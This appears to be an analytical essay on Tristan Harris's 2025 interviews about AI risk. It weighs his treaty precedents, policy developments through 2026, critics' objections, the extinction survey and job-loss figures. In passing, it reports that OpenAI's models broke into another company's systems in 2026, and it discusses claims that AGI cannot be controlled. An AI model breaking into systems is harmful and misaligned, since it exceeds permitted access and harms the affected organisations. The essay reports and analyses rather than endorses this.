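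**The nuclear test ban.** In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each could detect violations with its own instruments. They couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty didn't cover them, and both superpowers went on testing underground for decades. The treaty reduced fallout, but the arms race continued. Training an AI model resembles an underground test, since satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what it is computing. Harris can fairly reply that better seismic monitoring came later, after people had worked on the problem.

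**Human germline editing.** Harris told his TED audience that "even the US and China coordinated" to prevent research that could lead to designer babies. Each country has its own restrictions, but no treaty between them prevents such research. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The case shows that scientists and governments can hold back a technology without a treaty, but edited children offer a country no quick economic or military advantage.

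The Montreal Protocol is Harris's best example. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they later tightened the cuts into a phase-out. Countries report their production, restrict trade with outsiders and pay into a fund that helps poorer members. Independent checks work too. In 2018 scientists measured an unexpected rise in one banned chemical; they traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But manufacturers could sell substitutes that cooled a refrigerator just as well, whereas Harris's substitute for AGI is narrow AI, which wouldn't give its owner the general advantage that those racing to build AGI want.

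A 1995 protocol prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspection system, and armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide weapons. It is encouraging that states gave up the weapon before it became common, but they lost very little military power by doing so.

**The Indus Waters Treaty.** Harris told Bartlett that India and Pakistan had cooperated on their water supply for 60 years, even while fighting each other. He didn't mention that India had suspended the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty seven months earlier. *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) dates the decision to 23 April 2025, the day after militants killed 26 people at Pahalgam. The treaty gives Pakistan the three western rivers and India the three eastern ones, and provides for a commission and outside experts to settle disputes.

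On 31 August 2026 a court of arbitration in The Hague ruled that the suspension had no legal effect, according to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026). The court also noted that the treaty had stayed in force through several armed conflicts, which supports Harris's original point. News On AIR's *New Delhi rejects Court of Arbitration award on Indus Water Treaty* (2026) reports that India rejected the ruling and still considers the treaty suspended.

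Yet Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) found that India could use little more of the western rivers' water because it lacked reservoirs. Geography still protected Pakistan after India stopped honouring the agreement. If a country left an AI treaty and still had its chips, nothing similar would protect the other countries.

Harris said that China's leaders asked the Biden administration in 2023 to discuss AI risk, and that the two countries "ultimately agreed" to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The agreement, reached in Lima on 16 November 2024, was narrower. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two presidents agreed only that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Dawn* reported that China's official summary included the same point. The agreement leaves room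 for AI in other parts of the system, such as early warning.

In *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, Sullivan (2024) confirmed that the two sides had no such agreement when they met in 2023. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement a place to start and saw no imminent risk of either country handing the decision to AI. He didn't say who had first put AI on the agenda. The statement includes no way to verify compliance, and both governments promised only to refrain from something they apparently weren't planning to do. It shows that rivals can discuss AI safety, but a pause in AI development would require them to give up something they badly want.

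### Bartlett's counterexample

Bartlett raised climate change, the obvious missing case. He said he had heard the warnings since childhood, yet countries such as China still had no economic incentive to cut production enough. Harris conceded that agreement is harder to reach the more central a technology is to the economy, and that AI is harder than fossil fuels because it also brings scientific and military advantages. He called it the hardest coordination problem humanity will ever face.

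This concession weakens his list considerably. Ozone-destroying chemicals and blinding lasers were marginal to the economies that gave them up, so by Harris's own rule they are poor guides to AI. They do refute the claim that countries never coordinate, which is usually why he cites them. He also argued that the real winner of a technology race is the country that governs the technology best, because America beat China to social media and became more anxious and divided. That would make restraint a matter of self-interest, provided that a country can govern its AI well while a rival has a more powerful one.

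### What became of the proposals

Some of the domestic measures were already law when Harris spoke to Bartlett. In autumn 2025 California required companies to have procedures for companion chatbot users who express suicidal thoughts. It also required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and protected employees who report catastrophic risks. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover.

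Liability had made less progress. In July, the Future of Life Institute was still asking state legislatures to designate frontier models as products, through a model bill titled *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026). On testing, Reuters reported in December that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments are voluntary, whereas Harris asked for mandatory ones.

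The international half of his programme has moved from speculation to early diplomacy. When company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposed using trade limits to pace development. Axios reported that after a summit that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and neither government announced a limit on training or a system for monitoring chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, that agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks.

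## How audiences and critics responded

### Reach

Harris's plan depends on many people seeing the danger at once, and he told Bartlett that their interview was "one of the highest leverage moves" he could make. An unofficial fan site has two pages on the episode with nearly the same title. One, *AI Expert* (2025), listed 2.8 million YouTube views in April 2026, and the other, *AI Expert* (2025), listed about 4.0 million in June. Both figures are rough, because the episode probably didn't gain 1.2 million views in two months so long after its release.

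Harris's 2025 TED talk started more slowly. A copy of its TED page showed 382,557 plays on 17 May 2025, about five weeks after he gave it. By July 2024, TED had counted 3,429,819 views of his 2017 talk, *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day*, over seven years online.

Bartlett also gave listeners a reason to share the episode, whatever they or the people they sent it to thought of it. He offered each listener a personal link that tracked how many people they got to watch, and promised caps, diaries and other merchandise to those who spread it fastest. The official description, The Diary Of CEO's *AI Expert* (2025), offered points for every referral and prizes for collecting them.

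Fortune covered the episode about eleven weeks later in *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026), which summarised Harris's warnings about work. In the autumn of 2026, outlets across the political range featured him. He spoke to Fox News Radio in September and appeared in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) in October, while the celebrity news site TMZ ran *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Warns Humanity Is Halfway to Full Takeover* (2026). But by then Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that his post about extinction had drawn more than 100 million views. That is about 25 times the higher figure for the Bartlett episode. If Americans became more worried about AI that autumn, there isn't enough evidence to attribute much of the change to Harris.

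### Did he change anyone's mind?

To isolate Harris's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who had and hadn't watched him. National polls can't make that comparison, but people on both sides of the argument still use them to judge his effect.

In November 2025 David Sacks, the Trump adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups working on AI risk and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm. Roytburg describes a general attack and does not mention Harris or the Center for Humane Technology.

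The poll is poor evidence for Sacks's claim. Ipsos conducted it in 2024, before Harris's TED talk and the Bartlett interview. Stanford's AI Index reported that the American figure had risen by four points since 2022, a period in which Harris and Raskin gave "The AI Dilemma". The figure might have risen further without the warnings, but the rise doesn't show that propaganda worked. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, and not about the dangers that interest the billionaires. Harris talks about both, which makes his influence even harder to determine.

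### The charge of panic

Weiss-Blatt had already criticised Harris by name in 2023. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, she argued that he was reusing the methods of the Netflix film, which had actors play a social media algorithm as men in a control room. In their talk *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin called language models "Gollem-class AIs", after the clay creature of Jewish folklore, and described armies of them pointed at people's brains. Weiss-Blatt wrote that both the film and the talk blamed a monster for all the harm and left out other possible causes and the inconclusive research.

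Harris has a decent reply to criticism of the monster image. He and Raskin said in the same talk that they weren't describing systems with minds of their own, and his argument from incentives blames what companies reward, so it doesn't depend on software being malicious. But he keeps choosing such images. He told Bartlett that some cats were out of the bag but the "lions and super lions" were still to come.

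Weiss-Blatt's complaint about causes is harder to answer, and it also applies to the later interviews. Harris told Bartlett that the "very simple baby AI" behind social media had been enough "to wreck and break democracy" and to create the most anxious generation of our lifetime. He didn't need to present these disputed claims as settled, because the case for regulating AI early would still hold if social media had been only one of several causes.

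She also accused him of distracting people from real problems such as deepfakes, bias and weak cybersecurity. That criticism fits the 2023 talk better than the Bartlett interview. In the interview, he said a friend's mother had called him two days earlier, just after hearing what sounded like her daughter crying that someone was holding her hostage for money. He thought it was a scam using a cloned voice, but had to track his friend down to make sure.

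The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) made a similar case with more scorn. It called Harris a "science populist", the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan's term for storytellers who make science simple and sensational. Its most substantial argument was that caution also harms people. It blamed opposition to nuclear power for extra carbon emissions, and the campaign against genetically modified crops for blindness and deaths among children in poor countries. It also recounted that Harris, whose mother died of cancer, told Glenn Beck he would have refused a cure from AI that could have saved her if it also released "some demon into the world".

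Harris says he supports technology and opposes bad incentives, and researchers could still use narrow AI to look for cures. He could add that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. But he doesn't estimate how many people would die waiting for treatments that a more general system might have found sooner. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely could accept the rest of his reasoning and still think those deaths are too many to justify a delay.

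### The extinction survey

Both critics attacked the survey behind the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction. The journalist Kara Swisher had told Harris in person that the figure came from a single question with around 150 answers. He replied, "Don't trust one survey." Weeks later, according to The Daily Beast, he helped write a New York Times essay that relied on the same survey to repeat the comparison with boarding a plane when half its engineers see a 10% chance of a crash.

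AI Impacts, a research project, ran the survey in 2022. It contacted 4,271 researchers from two machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Only some of them received the questions about extinction. One question was about the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Techdirt reports that 162 people answered it, and 81 of them said 10% or more.

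"Half" is correct for those 162 respondents. If they were a random sample of researchers, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, which is tolerable. The bigger problem is that 83% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't reply, and those who worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. The question also covered outcomes in which humanity survives but is disempowered, while in Harris's plane analogy everyone dies.

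The wording made a large difference. Another question asked how likely AI was to cause the same outcomes by any route, and its 149 answers had a median of 5%, against 10% for the question about control. Losing control is only one of those routes, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Weiss-Blatt also objects that groups worried about AI paid for the survey. Their funding is a good reason to examine how AI Impacts phrased the questions, but it doesn't change what the respondents answered.

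A later and much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. This largely answers the complaint about sample size, though only about 15% of those invited took part. Harris could accurately say that roughly two-fifths to half of the AI researchers who answered a survey gave these odds, which would still be alarming.

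### Whether institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with Harris about how AI changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month as his TED talk, they argue that its effects will arrive over decades because organisations take that long to reorganise their work around a new tool. A model that reads scans better than any doctor does little for patients until a regulator approves it, insurers pay for it and hospitals change their routines.

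By November 2026 AI had advanced a great deal, and Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

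If banks, armies and hospitals adopt AI slowly, a company six months ahead can't turn its lead into control of the economy before its rivals catch up, which challenges the race argument's premise that the winner takes all.

Harris has two good answers. The first is that developers act on the prize they believe they can win, so a mistaken belief can drive a race as well as a true one. He told Bartlett to take the belief seriously "whether you believe it or not", because the people spending the money hold it. The second is that some harms can happen before anyone adopts the technology, so slow adoption is much less reassuring about hacking than about the speed of job losses. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in 2026, no institution had to rearrange its work first.

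Harris disagrees less with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan about remedies. The three want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Harris could support both while keeping his demands for testing and liability. He differs from them on how much managing those risks also depends on stopping the race to AGI.

Others think the danger calls for far more than Harris asks. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments must halt the development of superintelligence worldwide. The book isn't a reply to Harris, but if they are right, rules for companion chatbots and better protection for whistleblowers would barely address the danger. Harris told Bartlett that the public is confused by hearing two extremes, and he gave the book's title as one and the claim that AI will solve everything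 as the other.

### Believing the insiders

Much of what Harris knows about the companies comes from friends who work in them. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, the political communication scholar David Karpf (2026) accepts that such people are sincere when they say their technology might end humanity, but he doesn't think their sincerity is a reason to believe them. Almost everyone in AI safety, he writes, also belongs to the Rationalist community, which has long been preoccupied with superintelligence, so a hundred worried insiders may offer far fewer than a hundred independent judgements.

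Karpf wasn't writing about Harris, but his objection applies to only part of Harris's case. The race argument still holds, because insiders' beliefs drive the race and insiders are the best available witnesses to what they believe. The objection does apply to the claims that AGI is close and that nobody can control it. Those claims need evidence other than insiders' fear, such as the tests and the incidents of 2026.

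Writers on the left suspect that the alarm serves the companies. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. According to Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru thinks companies should face liability under existing laws and calls their pleas for new rules a ploy for regulatory capture. Lennard and Gebru were criticising the companies and their heads, as Harris does too. But he welcomed the executives' change of tone in September 2026, a response Gebru would consider naive.

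Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026) reconciles the two views. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group, said that nobody should trust the industry to regulate itself, but that people should believe it when it calls its products dangerous. She wants strict rules that deal with both the harm companies have already done and harm to come. Her position is close to Harris's, though her organisation is better known for campaigning against surveillance.

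### "Doomer"

Harris told Bartlett that people call him a doomer or a pessimist, but that he considers his approach "the deepest form of optimism", because someone who faces a bad future and still tries to change it must think change is possible. Near the end, he said a doomer would believe the outcome inevitable and think "there's nothing we can do". The Singju Post's transcript attributes this definition to Bartlett, but it often swaps the two speakers. The definition is almost certainly Harris's, because it responds to Bartlett's complaint that people in big tech think him a doomer and follows a line from *The Social Dilemma*.

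Some listeners remain fatalistic about technology. In *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, a short thread on the Privacy Guides forum about Harris's conversation with Sam Harris, one commenter insisted that whatever can come from technology eventually will. Another replied that a society that can construct many kinds of buildings doesn't have to construct them all. The second commenter had understood Tristan Harris's point, though a few anonymous posts are weak evidence of how his audience as a whole responded.

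His definition addresses the charge of fatalism but not Weiss-Blatt's charge that he frightens people with bad evidence, since an optimist can exaggerate too. Harris does want people to be afraid. He told Democracy Now! that the race changes once the fear of everyone losing exceeds each side's fear of losing to the other. Because his argument relies so heavily on fear, the facts behind it have to be right, and two numbers from the 2025 interviews are worth checking.

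### The 13%

Harris told Bartlett that a Stanford study of payroll data had found "a 13% job loss in AI exposed jobs" for young college-level workers at the start of their careers. The study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025), used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Its subjects were workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, whether or not they had been to college.

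The 13% figure is the decline in these workers' employment relative to that of people the same age in the least exposed occupations, after adjusting for firm-wide changes. If a firm employed 100 young people in each kind of job and the number in the less exposed jobs grew to 110, a 13% relative decline would leave about 96 in the exposed jobs, a loss of only four. In the study, employment of these young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, while older workers in the same occupations gained jobs. That pattern fits the idea that AI replaces beginners first, though payroll records can't show why a firm didn't hire someone.

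Harris left out the word "relative" but kept the two most important limits, to young workers and to jobs exposed to AI. Others left out the limit to exposed jobs. TVmaze's *Tristan Harris*, which summarizes his October 2025 *Daily Show* interview, states that AI has "dropped entry-level work by 13%", a claim that also covers young cooks and warehouse workers. Angelo wrote that AI was causing a 13% decline in jobs for early-career workers, which also omits the limit to exposed jobs and treats the cause as proven.

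Harris told Bartlett that people would either be top AI scientists with billion-dollar bonuses or have no job, then corrected himself, saying, "That wasn't quite right." The job losses he described have not happened so far. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled and employers had cut 6,000 jobs overall. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off more than a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend.

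These figures rule out mass unemployment by late 2026. They don't show whether the Stanford result has held up, because workers in their early twenties in exposed jobs are too small a group to move the national rate much. Layoff counts also miss companies that stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off.

### The two years

Harris told Bartlett that the industry's range for reaching AGI was two to ten years, which means between late 2027 and late 2035, counting from November 2025. The two-year deadline in the episode's title wasn't his.

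Most industry forecasts from a year later fall within that range. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier expected a longer wait, wrote in November that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

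Other forecasters gave much later dates. In a debate that Patel hosted the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat highly skilled professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, assuming that it does so this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events. These forecasts don't all concern the same milestone, and Legg's is considerably easier to reach than the panel's. Even so, Harris was reporting the industry's view, which is at the early end of the range.

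Harris was more cautious in the interview than its publicity suggested. The Diary Of A CEO's description said he would explain how AI "could trigger a global collapse by 2027 if left unchecked" and would take 99% of jobs by 2030. He makes neither prediction in the transcript. The jobs prediction resembles a forecast by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, an earlier guest on the show. The collapse prediction also appeared, almost word for word, in Fortune's headline, which attributed it to a "former Google ethicist". The fan site went further in *AI Expert* and attributed a direct quotation to Harris that does not appear in the transcript: "Within two years, AI will automate the majority of cognitive labor."
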